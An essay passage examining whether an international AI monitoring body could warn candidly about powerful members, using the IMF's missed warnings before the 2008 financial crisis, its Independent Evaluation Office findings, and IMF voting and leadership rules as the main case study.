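# Can an international AI monitoring body give candid warnings about its most powerful members?

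## How international monitoring works and what counts as a candid warning

An international monitoring body is an organisation or panel that assesses risks arising in its member states and reports on them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which also lends to countries in financial trouble, does this for economic risk. Other existing and proposed bodies cover risks from artificial intelligence. The difficulty for all of them is that the members whose conduct matters most to everyone else also tend to be the ones that provide the funding, supply the experts and could do the most damage by leaving.

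The difficulty is acute with AI because a handful of companies, mostly in the United States or China, build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, including those not yet released. The harm can occur in other countries, since someone who uses a model to break into hospital networks can target a hospital anywhere. In October 2026 the chair of the IMF's ministerial committee said that "advanced intelligence technologies" had boosted investment and trade but also carried risks, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026). That statement is too general to offend any member. A monitoring body would have to specify which system it was warning about, where it was built and what it might do, and the warning would often concern one of the body's two strongest members.

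The IMF has a longer record of monitoring its members than any AI body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it gave few clear warnings about the United States, the United Kingdom and other large economies, and its own evaluators later published a detailed account of why.

### How the IMF monitors its members

The IMF calls its monitoring "surveillance". The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* notes that it covers all 191 members, and that the IMF set out to review the whole system in 2026 after criticism from its largest shareholder, the United States. Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty obliges each member to consult with the IMF and supply the information it needs. Surveillance at first covered exchange rates. A 1978 amendment added monetary, fiscal and financial policies, according to a history of surveillance the IMF published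 in 2024.

The regular review of one member is the Article IV consultation, normally held every twelve months. Under the IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022) it goes like this:

1. A team of IMF economists writes an internal note on the issues it means to raise and the advice it means to give. Other departments review the note, and Management (the Managing Director and deputies) clears it.
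2. The team holds a round of meetings, the "mission", with the country's officials, and also with businesses and civil society groups. It collects new data and closes with a statement of its main findings.
3. The team writes a staff report containing a forecast, an account of the risks, the officials' views and the staff's own appraisal. The departments review it, and Management clears it again.
4. The report goes to the Executive Board, the directors who represent the member governments. The director for the country under review files a written statement, the other directors question the staff, and the chair sums up. The Board's norm is to meet within 65 days of the end of the talks, or 90 for low-income members.
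5. The IMF publishes the report if the government consents.

To protect their frankness, staff must not negotiate the report's text with the government or show drafts to the government or any Executive Director. Another rule limits that frankness a little by requiring staff to discuss every issue in the report with officials beforehand, so that nothing in it surprises them. The IMF aptly describes the Board meeting as peer review, since the people who hear the criticism represent governments that will each be reviewed in turn.

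Besides reviewing individual countries, the IMF assesses the world economy. Its main public messages come in two flagship reports, each issued twice a year. The *World Economic Outlook* covers growth and inflation, and the *Global Financial Stability Report* covers banks and markets. The Board also discusses global risks in strictly confidential sessions. Formally, only views the Board endorses are the IMF's. The flagship reports carry the views of staff, but policymakers and the press treat those views as the IMF's.

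The account of what went wrong before 2008 comes from *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO). The IEO, founded in 2001, works independently of Management and at arm's length from the Board. For the report, a team read internal and published documents and interviewed staff, Board members and officials in member countries. The team acknowledged that it wrote with hindsight, and it aimed to draw lessons rather than hold individuals to account.

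### Six tests for a warning

When that evaluation came out, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then Managing Director, conceded that the IMF had failed to warn "in a sufficiently early, pointed and effective way", as Institutional Investor reported. "Early" and "pointed" describe the warning. "Effective" depends at least as much on who is listening, so it needs separate treatment. A warning counts as candid here if it meets six conditions, all of them together:

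1. The monitor names the member, or the company or AI system at issue.
2. It states how likely the harm is and how large it could be.
3. It puts the warning in its headline message.
4. It speaks while somebody can still act.
5. It tells the other members as well as the one it criticises.
6. It is as severe as it would be towards a weaker member on the same facts.

Warnings that don't name countries are less useful, even to the monitor's own staff. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office cites a survey in which almost half of the respondents in the IMF's area departments, the units that cover particular countries, said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The most common reason was that its analysis gave them no insights about the countries they covered. A finance ministry is unlikely to find such warnings more useful.

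A warning that gives neither the likelihood nor the size of a risk conveys almost nothing. "Advanced AI could cause serious harm" is equally true of a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and an even chance of a brief banking disruption. The IMF has a working model for reporting both quantities. Every Article IV report must include a Risk Assessment Matrix, a table of the main risks with their relative likelihood and economic impact. The country team judges the impact on its country, but for global risks it must take the description and likelihood from a central list that Management approves. This keeps reports consistent, and it also means that the people closest to a country do not fully control the likelihoods in its report.

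A monitoring body that fails the headline test can appear to pass, because it has published the finding somewhere. Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, gives a recent example in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*. In their 2026 review of the United States, IMF staff projected government debt of 140 percent of GDP by 2031 and called the country's fiscal path "a growing global stability risk". In their review of China, they estimated that the currency was undervalued by 12 to 21 percent. None of these findings appeared in the Managing Director's main speech that spring, the *World Economic Outlook* or the communiqué of the ministerial committee. Anyone could read them in the country reports, but most people who follow the IMF hear the speech instead.

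Whether a warning is timely depends on the action it is meant to prompt. A host government that hears of a dangerous capability before a model's release can ask the company to hold the model back. Once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies, but hospitals and power companies can still strengthen their defences. It is therefore better for a monitor to say which actions are still possible when it issues a warning.

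Telling the other members is different from telling the public. Officials told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that their discussions with IMF missions were usually candid. Such candour has some value, but a country exposed to its neighbour's banks learns nothing from a frank talk in the neighbour's finance ministry. A staff report that a government declines to publish still goes to the Executive Board, so the other governments have it, as the fifth condition requires. Publication also informs everyone else, including the voters and journalists who might press a government to respond.

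The IMF calls the last condition evenhandedness and defines it as treating members in similar circumstances similarly. Its staff guidance still allows deeper analysis of countries that pose more risk to the system, so an evenhanded monitor would normally examine its biggest members more closely. The IMF has found the standard hard to meet. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) lists evenhandedness as one of five problems that recurred across the office's first 20 studies.

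Few weaker states host a frontier AI developer, so the monitor may have no real case to compare with a powerful member's. It then has to construct one, for example by giving a second set of reviewers the same evidence with the company and country removed.

### Candour is not accuracy, independence or traction

A candid warning can turn out wrong. Between 2004 and 2007 the IMF repeatedly warned that the imbalance between American borrowing and other countries' saving could end in a disorderly fall of the dollar, and it told the United States to cut its deficit. The crisis that came had a different cause, and investors bought dollars for safety. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office did not fault the IMF for failing to predict the crisis. It asked whether staff had identified the risks building up in the financial system and what they had told members about them. This seems the right standard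 for AI monitoring too. Evaluators can judge whether a monitor was candid from a single warning, but they need many warnings to judge whether its estimates are accurate, because an accident with a one-in-ten chance usually won't happen.

The dollar episode also shows that the IMF can be blunt with its most powerful member on one subject while saying very little on another. Calling the IMF candid or timid overall would hide this difference, which anyone designing a monitoring body needs to know about.

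Independence is freedom from control or pressure by the party under review. It helps a monitor give candid warnings but doesn't guarantee them, because a monitor under no pressure may still find nothing to criticize. IMF staff and management told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that American officials had put no overt pressure on them to change their messages, yet the IMF largely endorsed the financial practices that led to the crisis.

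The IMF defines traction as the quality of its dialogue with members and its influence on their decisions. Its staff have found traction weak when they advise rich countries on monetary and external policy, possibly because those countries have plenty of experts of their own. A frank warning that a government ignores lacks traction but is still candid. The distinction matters when evaluating a monitor, because scoring only influence will reward advice that the member was going to follow anyway.

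Candour can also conflict with preventing harm. In its 2024 history, the IMF cast itself as a "ruthless truth teller", but it instructs staff to give candid messages on risks "but without undermining confidence". The concern about confidence is real, since a public warning about a weak bank can start a run on it. Similarly, a public warning that explains how an AI model defeats a specific defence could help an attacker. Either danger may justify keeping a detail from the public, but it is harder to see how it would justify keeping the warning from the other governments.

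### Two kinds of silence

A monitor may fail to warn of a risk because it did not see it, or because it saw it and would not say so. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found both failures at the IMF. It attributed the first to groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive, like-minded group not to question its basic assumptions, and to intellectual capture, in which a monitor adopts the views of those it monitors out of respect for their expertise. It attributed the second to self-censorship, holding back criticism for fear of trouble, without having been told to.

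A monitoring panel can fail to warn of a danger even when nobody suppresses its findings. Suppose a panel reviews a new model from a company in a powerful state. Most of its reviewers have worked at similar companies and trust the industry's standard tests. The model does well on those tests, and the panel reports no serious concern. The tests don't cover the control software of power stations, and nobody has tried the model on it. Five months later, a criminal group does so. The panel's files contain no suppressed draft or email raising concerns, because the reviewers hadn't seen the danger. Better job protection would therefore have made no difference. The panel needed people with other backgrounds and a habit of testing what the company had not.

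Now suppose a second panel does test the model on the power-station software, and the model takes control of it in three out of ten attempts. The first draft names the model, the company and the country. The team leader remembers that this government once asked for a colleague's removal from a review. Without being asked, she changes the passage to say that some advanced systems may pose challenges for critical infrastructure. A year earlier, the same team named a small country's model in a headline for succeeding once in ten attempts. The published sentence now fails on naming, on likelihood and size, and on evenhandedness. The panel already had every fact it needed, so more data or better analysts would not help. A rule that all members receive the test result as the team first recorded it might help, as might managers who back their staff when a government complains.

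A reform is wasted if it addresses the wrong cause of a failure. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that IMF teams working on advanced economies had typically received the data they asked for, and it doubted that they would have known what to do with more. More access to information, the natural demand after a failure, may therefore not fix the problem.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a monitoring body missed a risk or chose not to report it. If a risk appears in an early draft but not in the final text, someone chose to leave it out. When no draft mentions the risk, it may be that nobody saw it, or that the author thought it unwise to write down. Such self-censorship leaves no written record, so only confidential interviews or surveys will reveal it. Mühleisen proposes that the IMF regularly survey its staff on whether their messages reach the Board and the public without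 being weakened.

The two silences also reinforce each other. In the first invented case, a junior reviewer might have thought of the power-station test but dropped the idea because the company would dislike it. The panel would then have missed the risk because someone was unwilling to raise it. Even the IMF's evaluators, who had access to the files and to staff willing to talk, wrote that their ranking of the causes rested on subjective judgement.

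### Where the comparison with the IMF is weaker

The IMF judges what governments do, whereas an AI body would judge systems that companies build, together with the governments that host and regulate those companies. Governments signed the IMF's treaty and owe it data, but companies would not be members of an AI body and would owe it only what their own governments made them hand over. The host government may itself know little about an unreleased model. It is unclear whether these differences make candour harder. A warning about one company's product leaves the government room to agree, unlike a warning about its own budget. But a government that regards the company as a national asset may take the criticism just as personally.

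The IMF also lends money, which gives borrowers a reason to listen to it. Diplomat Nepal's *IMF Executive Board Concludes 2026 Article IV Consultation with Nepal* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Board concluded Nepal's Article IV consultation together with the last review of a loan programme, releasing a payment of 42.9 million dollars. The largest members do not borrow, so the IMF can only try to persuade them. An AI body with no loans to offer would be in that position with every member, so the IMF's dealings with its strongest members are a better guide to it than its dealings with borrowers, which may mislead. Some of the IMF's bluntness towards small countries could come from the loans, in which case an AI body might treat strong and weak members alike by being gentle with all of them.

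The IMF differs most from an AI monitoring body in whose safety is at stake. Its firmest authority concerns policies that endanger a member's own stability, whereas an AI body would exist in large part because of harm to other countries. IMF staff must discuss economic policies that could significantly harm the wider system. But if such a policy serves the member's own stability, the IMF guidance lets them only suggest an alternative, not require a change. This part of the mandate can be especially weak on climate policy. The IMF "strongly encourages" its staff to discuss what each of the 20 largest emitters of greenhouse gases is contributing to the global effort, which the guidance explains means the discussion is voluntary. If the government refuses to engage, the staff report leaves the subject out.

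## What the IMF told its largest members from 2004 to 2007

The Executive Board discussed the evaluation on 26 January 2011, and the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published it two weeks later. It covers the period from 2004 until the crisis began in mid-2007, with some material from 2008. The office split the work into studies of the IMF's assessments of the world economy, its reviews of the financial centres where the crisis began, and its reviews of other countries that the crisis reached. The studies covered 39 countries and the European Union.

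### How the evaluators worked

The evaluators examined how staff had done their work rather than how well they had predicted events. They asked what staff had noticed and said, whether staff had worked out how trouble in banks could spread to the wider economy and to other countries, and what had made it hard to deliver difficult messages.

The researchers triangulated documents, interviews and case studies, treating agreement between independent sources as confirmation. When one account stood alone, they looked for further evidence and discarded the account if they found none. The anonymous staff remarks they quote are therefore stronger evidence than such remarks usually are, since each expresses a view that many others shared. But the method has a drawback in a study of an institution that ignored lone voices. If only one economist saw a government put pressure on a mission, the researchers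 would probably have left out that account.

Hindsight makes the verdict on the IMF harsher than it might have been. Sanjay Dhar, who wrote the background paper on the United States for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, compared the IMF with the outside analysts who had proved most perceptive and left out those who had missed the danger. He chose the best analysts because they had the most to teach, and he acknowledged that this affected his conclusions. The evaluators also chose some countries with hindsight. Besides the members of the G20 and several financial centres, they included countries that had turned to the IMF for loans or credit lines after the crisis. Such a sample helps identify warnings that the IMF should have given, but it can't show how many false alarms the IMF would have raised if it had warned more readily.

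### The public message

In the years before the crisis, American lenders made "subprime" loans, which were mortgages given to risky borrowers on lax terms. Banks bundled these loans into securities and sold the securities to investors around the world, a practice called securitisation. Much of the risk stayed with the banks, or with firms whose failure would hurt the banks, but the prevailing view was that securitisation made banks safer by spreading the losses among many holders. House prices peaked in mid-2006, defaults rose, and by August 2007 banks were short of funds because they had become unwilling to lend to each other.

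The Independent Evaluation Office collected the IMF's main messages from these years. Here they are beside the events of the time.

| Date | What the IMF said | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2004 | The world outlook is "among the rosiest" in a decade | US interest rates are below inflation |
| July 2005 | The US financial sector is "resilient and well regulated" | US house prices are rising at a double-digit annual rate |
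| April 2006 | The world economy is in "an extraordinary purple patch" | US house prices are about three months from their peak |
| April 2007 | Growth will stay strong, and risks have declined since September | New Century, the second-largest subprime lender, goes bankrupt |
| July 2007 | The main US banks are "in a sound financial position" | Bear Stearns, an investment bank, closes two funds that held subprime securities |
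| August 2007 | The world outlook is "very favorable" | The French bank BNP Paribas stops investors withdrawing from three funds |
| October 2007 | Financial turmoil could derail growth, but large banks can cope | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has begun cutting interest rates |
| April 2008 | Financial losses could reach 1 trillion dollars | Bear Stearns has collapsed, and a rival has bought it with Federal Reserve financing |
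| July 2008 | The risk of an extreme financial event has eased (to the Board, in confidence) | US regulators put the mortgage lender IndyMac into receivership |

By April 2006, IMF staff had reported in the *World Economic Outlook* that more than 40 percent of the previous year's home-purchase mortgages let borrowers pay only the interest or let the debt grow. They still concluded that the effect of a housing slowdown on the financial sector was "likely to be limited", because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and securitisation had spread the risk. Past defaults were a poor guide, since loans of this kind had only recently become common.

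The review of the United States two months later examined the question in more detail, but staff were no more worried. They estimated that in 2005 house prices had been 15 to 20 percent above the level that economic fundamentals could justify, and concluded that this was "probably not" a bubble. They also tested how the largest banks would cope with a property slump, and found that the banks' capital ratio would fall by about one percentage point from a starting level above 11 percent. The test covered only the loans that banks had kept. It left out their mortgage-backed securities because staff assumed that banks could sell these at face value if they had to. As Dhar points out in his paper for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, these securities may have been the riskiest part of the banks' exposure. Other IMF staff ran a similar exercise internally that year, got somewhat harsher results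 and called their estimates "crude and partial".

The IMF praised American financial regulation more than it criticized it. In 2007 its staff commended the American practice of supervising the core banks and leaving much of the rest to the market, described the lightly regulated firms as "laboratories of innovation", and recommended the model to others. Staff told Germany in 2006 that its banks' profits lagged behind international levels and that innovation "needs to advance further". A year later they noted that cautious Canadian banks earned much less on their assets than American ones. The IMF wanted such countries to loosen some rules that later helped to protect them. A senior IMF official told the evaluators that the high profits of American and British banks were one of the main danger signs the IMF missed.

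In February 2007, an internal IMF task force cited the 2006 review of the United States as an example of best practice in examining a financial sector.

IMF staff first analysed subprime lending in their July 2007 review of the United States, more than six months after problems with the loans surfaced. They described the conflicts of interest that had weakened lending standards, and the rating agencies' part in them. But they reported market participants' estimates of the banks' losses without examining the assumptions behind them, and those estimates turned out far too low.

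In April 2008 the IMF broke with its earlier assessments. Staff estimated that losses could reach 1 trillion dollars and said that some large institutions might be insolvent. Senior officials in some advanced economies criticised the figure as alarmist. That July, its review of the United States bluntly blamed supervisors for failing to restrain lending and outdated rules for allowing it. By then, though, events had settled most of the argument, and the IMF's leaders were again reassuring the public that summer, saying that the United States had "avoided a hard landing". The IMF's own financial experts found in 2008 that the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, could severely damage other institutions.

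### What people inside the IMF already knew

Staff described many of the relevant risks in the *Global Financial Stability Report*. They repeatedly noted that cheap money was pushing asset prices too high, that investors had grown complacent, and that credit risk was moving from banks to institutions that regulators watched less closely. In 2005 they called a shortage of liquidity, meaning ready cash and buyers, a major "blind spot". But the report's headline message was optimistic. Even in April 2007, when staff warned of a possible "disorderly correction", they added that the foundations of global stability were strong. The *World Economic Outlook* was more optimistic still, and the IMF's leaders based their speeches mainly on it.

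Some members of the Executive Board objected at the time. In the spring of 2005, one director said that the staff's favourable assessment "merely describes the calm before the storm". That autumn an IMF department warned colleagues that the most damaging bubbles last long enough for almost every institution to believe in a new paradigm. In 2006 the *Global Financial Stability Report*, one of the IMF's two main publications, concluded that financial innovation was making the system "more resilient", even though most of the staff reviewers, Management and many Board members were unconvinced, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

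A team of IMF financial experts also warned of risks in American mortgages, in a 2006 background paper for talks on global imbalances between the United States, China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the euro area. The team wrote that there was little data on how often newer kinds of mortgage defaulted. They added that banks in several countries had invested in American mortgages and nobody knew who would ultimately bear the risk, so losses might spread from one institution to the next. Nobody followed up on the warning, and a year later events unfolded much as the team had described.

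The most prominent dissenter was Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's Economic Counsellor, or chief economist. In August 2005 he spoke at a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on whether financial development had made the world riskier. He said that financial innovation helped to spread risk but could, under some conditions, leave countries more exposed than before. Investment managers' pay encouraged them to take risks, and low interest rates encouraged them further, which could push asset prices away from their real value. The market in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, was growing exponentially. If banks suffered losses and nobody could tell which ones, money would flow only to the few banks that were beyond doubt. Those banks might not trust the others enough to lend to them, and the market in loans between banks could freeze. Rajan asked supervisors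 to be more vigilant and to prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn".

The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument in later publications, but the IMF's work programme and flagship reports didn't change. When the evaluators asked why, the most common answer was that colleagues had thought the danger improbable, mainly because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. That doesn't answer Rajan's argument, because he had called the downturn improbable himself and argued that its cost made it worth preparing for. Some staff said that others at the IMF resented his taking the lead on financial matters. Under either explanation, Rajan's status as chief economist got him an audience but didn't oblige anyone to respond, and the evaluators concluded that it was unclear whose job it was to act on his concerns.

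### Who got the warnings

Ireland and the United Kingdom are the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison. Both had property booms and banks that relied on borrowed money from abroad, and the same unit of the IMF's European Department covered both. Staff warned Ireland that an overheated property market threatened its financial system. In the United Kingdom, they discussed falling house prices as a threat to consumer spending and said little about the banks. When they examined British finance in February 2006, they had noticed more subprime lending and a growing dependence on wholesale markets, where banks borrow from other institutions instead of depositors, but concluded that the British banking system was among the strongest in the advanced economies. The treatment of the two countries differed only in degree, because IMF experts who examined Ireland's financial sector later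 in 2006 also called the outlook "positive".

The IMF told Switzerland more about its banks than it told the other big financial centres about theirs. In May 2007 IMF experts raised the heavy borrowing and foreign exposure of the two largest Swiss banks, and considered how a US housing slump might affect them. Swiss officials told the evaluators they had appreciated the frankness. The IMF's main staff report that followed was more upbeat and did not fully convey these concerns. Still, the case is evidence that staff could discuss dangerous banks with a rich and expert government without a breakdown in relations.

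The IMF's treatment of Iceland is hard to explain as deference to a powerful member, since the IMF had little to lose by offending it. Iceland's banks had grown from about 100 percent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. Staff nevertheless called its prospects "enviable" in 2007 and worried mostly about overheating. At the Board meeting, one member said Iceland was in effect operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The IMF then left the country without a mission chief for about six months. In August 2008 it issued two reports on Iceland, one relatively reassuring about the banks and one alarming about the economy. The three largest banks failed that autumn.

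IMF staff generally spoke more plainly to emerging economies. Nancy Wagner, who compared the countries for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, found that staff clearly warned emerging economies about credit booms, unsustainable debt and risky financial practices, but typically did not warn advanced economies with similar weaknesses. Staff were so concerned about Latvia that in early 2007 they set up a group from several departments to monitor its economy closely and draw up contingency plans. But they also told Hungary in 2007 that its short-term risks had receded, and it needed a rescue the next year.

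The IMF's treatment of Iceland and Switzerland suggests that its frankness did not depend on a country's size alone. It may have depended more on whether staff thought of the country as prone to financial crises. But in a survey of country officials reported in the Independent Evaluation Office's *How Did Country Authorities View the IMF’s Performance?*, 86 percent of respondents from large emerging economies said that surveillance served the interests of the IMF's largest shareholders. The survey measured perceptions and doesn't show what staff intended. Still, members who think a monitor is partial will be less likely to believe its criticism of them.

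### The exercise that left out the rich

In 2001, after a run of crises in Asia and elsewhere, the IMF launched the Vulnerability Exercise. Staff from several departments rated emerging economies for weaknesses in their government finances, financial sectors and dealings with the rest of the world, and the ratings fed into the country reviews. In the round based on data from September 2007, every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme had a medium or high rating. This is limited evidence that the ratings were accurate, since an exercise that rated every country as vulnerable would have the same record. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also credits the ratings with getting departments to work together and strengthening what staff told the countries most at risk.

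The exercise excluded advanced economies. In 2003 and 2004, some senior staff and Executive Directors had proposed including them, and several of these economies had suffered serious financial crises not long before. The evaluators could not fully establish why the idea failed. Some senior staff said it would have been "uncomfortable" to tell governments that their countries were on the list.

The IMF added the advanced economies in 2009, and staff tested the new method on data that had been available in 2006. It rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as being at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. Its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble, so this does not prove that an earlier version would have identified them. But with an earlier version, staff would have had to rate the United States every year and defend the rating to colleagues. This is probably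 the most useful episode in the evaluation for anyone designing a monitoring body. Nobody had to soften a finding about a powerful member, because the IMF had left the advanced economies out of the work that could have produced one.

### The six tests applied

The IMF's warnings about American mortgages and banks before August 2007 come closest to passing the test of naming. In April 2006, staff called the American housing market a key uncertainty. But their warnings about banks and complex securities were mostly about markets in general, and readers would not have learned from them which country's regulators needed to act.

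The IMF's warnings did not make clear how likely or how large the risks were. Officials complained to the Independent Evaluation Office of a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization", and asked how a government was supposed to respond to it. The warnings were also not prominent in the reports, which mattered because many officials said they only had time to read the executive summaries.

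Tighter lending rules would have helped most, but by the time the first IMF analysis appeared in July 2007, they would have applied to few new loans. American lenders issued about $1 trillion of subprime and similar mortgages in 2006, less than half that in 2007, mainly in the first six months, and only $64 billion in 2008. A clear warning could still have helped other countries, which had more than a year to prepare before Lehman failed.

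The evaluators checked whether the IMF was more candid in private, and found that what staff told the Board in confidential sessions was largely the same as what the IMF told the public. According to their chart, staff raised oil prices as a risk fifteen times in these sessions between 2004 and 2008, banks' balance sheets four times, and credit derivatives, the class of contracts that worried Rajan, once. In March 2007 staff told the Board that the early market turbulence did not call for a fundamental reassessment, and the IMF gave the same view to the G7 and the G20. Staff sometimes gave governments their more sensitive messages orally and in private, but some of the officials who received these messages admitted that they could not remember them.

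The IMF was not evenhanded in how it treated the United Kingdom compared with Ireland and the emerging economies, or in how it designed the Vulnerability Exercise.

The warnings about the dollar were much better. Staff named the United States, gave the risk the most prominence, raised it years in advance and told every member. It may have been easier to tell American politicians to borrow less, as economists often do, than to tell the Federal Reserve that it had misjudged its own banks.

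### The defence

Almost all the officials the evaluators interviewed agreed that the IMF had not warned them sufficiently, but few blamed it. They said that most observers, themselves included, had missed the danger: "Neither we nor the IMF staff exercised imagination." People who made the same mistake have some reason to be lenient, but they were right that it was common. Of the few who had spoken out, the officials most often named William White, of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, and the economist Nouriel Roubini. Roubini had given his warning in a lecture at the IMF in September 2006. The fact that almost nobody saw the crisis coming is therefore a better excuse for individual economists than for the IMF, which had heard from several of those who did.

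On the day of publication, the IMF (2011) announced that management and staff broadly endorsed the recommendations. Managing Director Strauss-Kahn called the failure "a humbling fact" and said that reforms begun since 2007 already dealt with many of the recommendations.

Staff accepted the recommendations but disputed the evaluators' explanation of the failure. In a written reply, which the IMF published, they objected that "groupthink" described the failure as much as it explained it. They said the evaluators should have looked harder at whether staff had considered dissenting views. Staff believed they had, but that they had misjudged how those views stood up against the much larger body of evidence for the mainstream view. They also thought the evaluators had dismissed missing data as a cause too quickly. Finally, they said the evaluators had quoted selectively, because the full reports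 on Britain and the United States mentioned many of the weaknesses, and staff had misjudged only how much these mattered to the system as a whole.

Part of this reply is persuasive. If staff weighed the dissenters' case and rejected it in good faith, they made an error of judgement that no protection for outspoken employees would have prevented. But the complaint about quotation supports much of what the evaluators had found, which was that the risks were in the text while the headlines gave a different message. The reply also doesn't explain why staff saw a threat to the banks from Dublin's property market but not from London's, or why the IMF had rated only emerging economies for vulnerability. If staff had simply misunderstood how finance works, they should have made the same mistake about every country.

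The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasising risks in the countries that matter most to the system. The staff's best argument against this was that it could lead to routine lists of dangers that nobody believed, and that governments would listen less as a result. The evaluation has no data on false alarms with which to answer them, because it studied a period that ended in a crisis. The best remedy for both understated risks and false alarms may be to state how likely each risk is and how much damage it could do. A monitor that puts a risk at one in ten can repeat the warning for years without losing credibility, provided that its readers check its estimates against what happens.

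The IMF Independent Evaluation Office sorted the causes into four groups. Analytical weaknesses included groupthink, deference to central banks' expertise, and economic models that barely included banks. Organisational impediments included departments that did not share what they knew and reviewers who saw drafts too late to change them. Internal governance problems included careers that rewarded agreement, rapid turnover of staff and leaders, and unclear responsibility for follow-up. Political constraints ranged from governments negotiating over wording to staff censoring themselves. The evaluators gave most weight to the analytical weaknesses and said that political constraints "may have also had some impact", but warned that such weights were subjective and that many of the factors could equally fit in another group. The clearest example is self-censorship, which the main evaluation lists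 among the political constraints but which Dhar, writing only about the United States, made one of three main causes.

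## Setting up the body: membership, votes, money and appointments

IMF staff held back criticism of the United States before 2008, although American officials put no overt pressure on them. They already knew how much the IMF depended on its largest member. A monitoring body's founding rules determine who belongs to it, who votes, who pays and who chooses its leader, so they also determine what a displeased member can do to it.

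### Who holds power at the IMF

A member's quota, its basic financial contribution to the IMF, determines most of its votes. The United States has 16.49 percent of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Half of the votes are enough for most day-to-day decisions, but major ones need 85 percent, so the other 190 members, who together hold 83.51 percent, cannot pass one over an American objection. No other country can block a major decision alone, according to Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025). China, with 6.08 percent, would need allies holding about another 9 percent. Ethiopia shares a seat on the Executive Board with 16 other African countries, and the group has 1.40 percent of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*.

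China accounted for 17.7 percent of the world economy in 2024, almost three times its share of IMF votes. In *A Challenging Imperative*, Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques calculated that if the IMF applied its formula to every existing quota, China would have 13.84 percent of the votes and the United States would have 13.99 percent, too few to keep its veto. They called that outcome a "non-starter" in current negotiations.

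The United States can veto a change to the IMF's size or constitution, but not the wording of a staff report. In 2023 the members' governors approved a 50 percent increase in quotas, which takes effect only once members with 85 percent of the quotas consent (IMF 2025). The United States has 17.42 percent, so the increase needs its consent, which requires an act of Congress. The US Treasury says it wants the increase, but Congress left it out of a spending bill in March 2026, as David Lawder reported for Reuters. By then the IMF had waited more than two years, which gave its leaders a continuing reason not to annoy American legislators.

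The Board also appoints the Managing Director for a renewable five-year term. Governors and Executive Directors may nominate a citizen of any member country, and the Board draws up a shortlist of three. The Board can choose by a majority of votes but has so far done so by consensus, according to the IMF (2024). The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported in 2008 that, in practice, the governments with the largest quotas negotiate over the candidates and by convention choose a European. Woods (2024) traces the convention to a longstanding agreement between Europeans and Americans. The First Deputy Managing Director has always been an American.

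The Managing Director hires and dismisses the staff, clears their reports and chairs the Board. Managing Directors are by practice appointed by consensus, so one who wants a second term needs the goodwill of the United States while also deciding whether to approve warnings about it.

### The participation dilemma

The United States and China could put similar pressure on an AI monitoring body, or they could simply stay away. The argument that this makes candour impossible goes roughly like this:

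1. The body needs both powers, because most of the companies building frontier AI are there, and so is most of the evidence.
2. Either power can refuse to join, withhold money or leave, at little cost to itself.
3. A candid warning about a power makes it more likely to do one of these things.
4. The body loses more when a power leaves than when it softens a warning.

If all four premises are true, the body's leaders have good reason to soften what they say about the two members that matter most. But some of the premises are stronger than others.

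The body often doesn't need both powers for models already on the market. Anyone can pay to use and test a commercial model, or download one whose weights are public. Roubini described the danger in American housing before 2008 without any power to demand data. Unreleased models are different, because only the company and perhaps its government can examine them.

Companies sometimes cooperate when their governments don't. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, with promises that included outside testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States did not sign, but neither did Google or Meta, and none of the ten was Chinese. A company that volunteers can also change its mind, and its government may be able to forbid it to share anything sensitive. So the premise holds for the systems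 where an early warning would be most valuable.

**Can a powerful member leave without losing much?** In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been its largest contributor, giving about 1.3 billion dollars over 2022 and 2023. As American and other aid shrank, the WHO's members approved a budget of 4.2 billion dollars for 2026 and 2027, 21 percent below the original proposal. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific body on which many proposals for an AI panel are modelled.

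China has more often stayed in institutions and used its position to influence them. Chinese officials reportedly blocked a World Bank report that recommended reform of China's state-owned companies, and pressed bank officials to improve China's rating in another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). China also helped found a rival, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, in 2016, and holds 26.4 percent of the votes there. Dissatisfaction with its small share at the older institutions was widely seen as one of its motives. The premise is therefore sound, but it omits that a member can do as much damage by staying as by leaving.

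The claim that candour drives powers away is the weakest step in the argument. The best evidence from AI is the American objection to the UN AI panel, a group of 40 experts whose job is to summarise existing research. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. When the panel's membership came up for approval on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay sided with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia, China and Russia all voted for the list of members.

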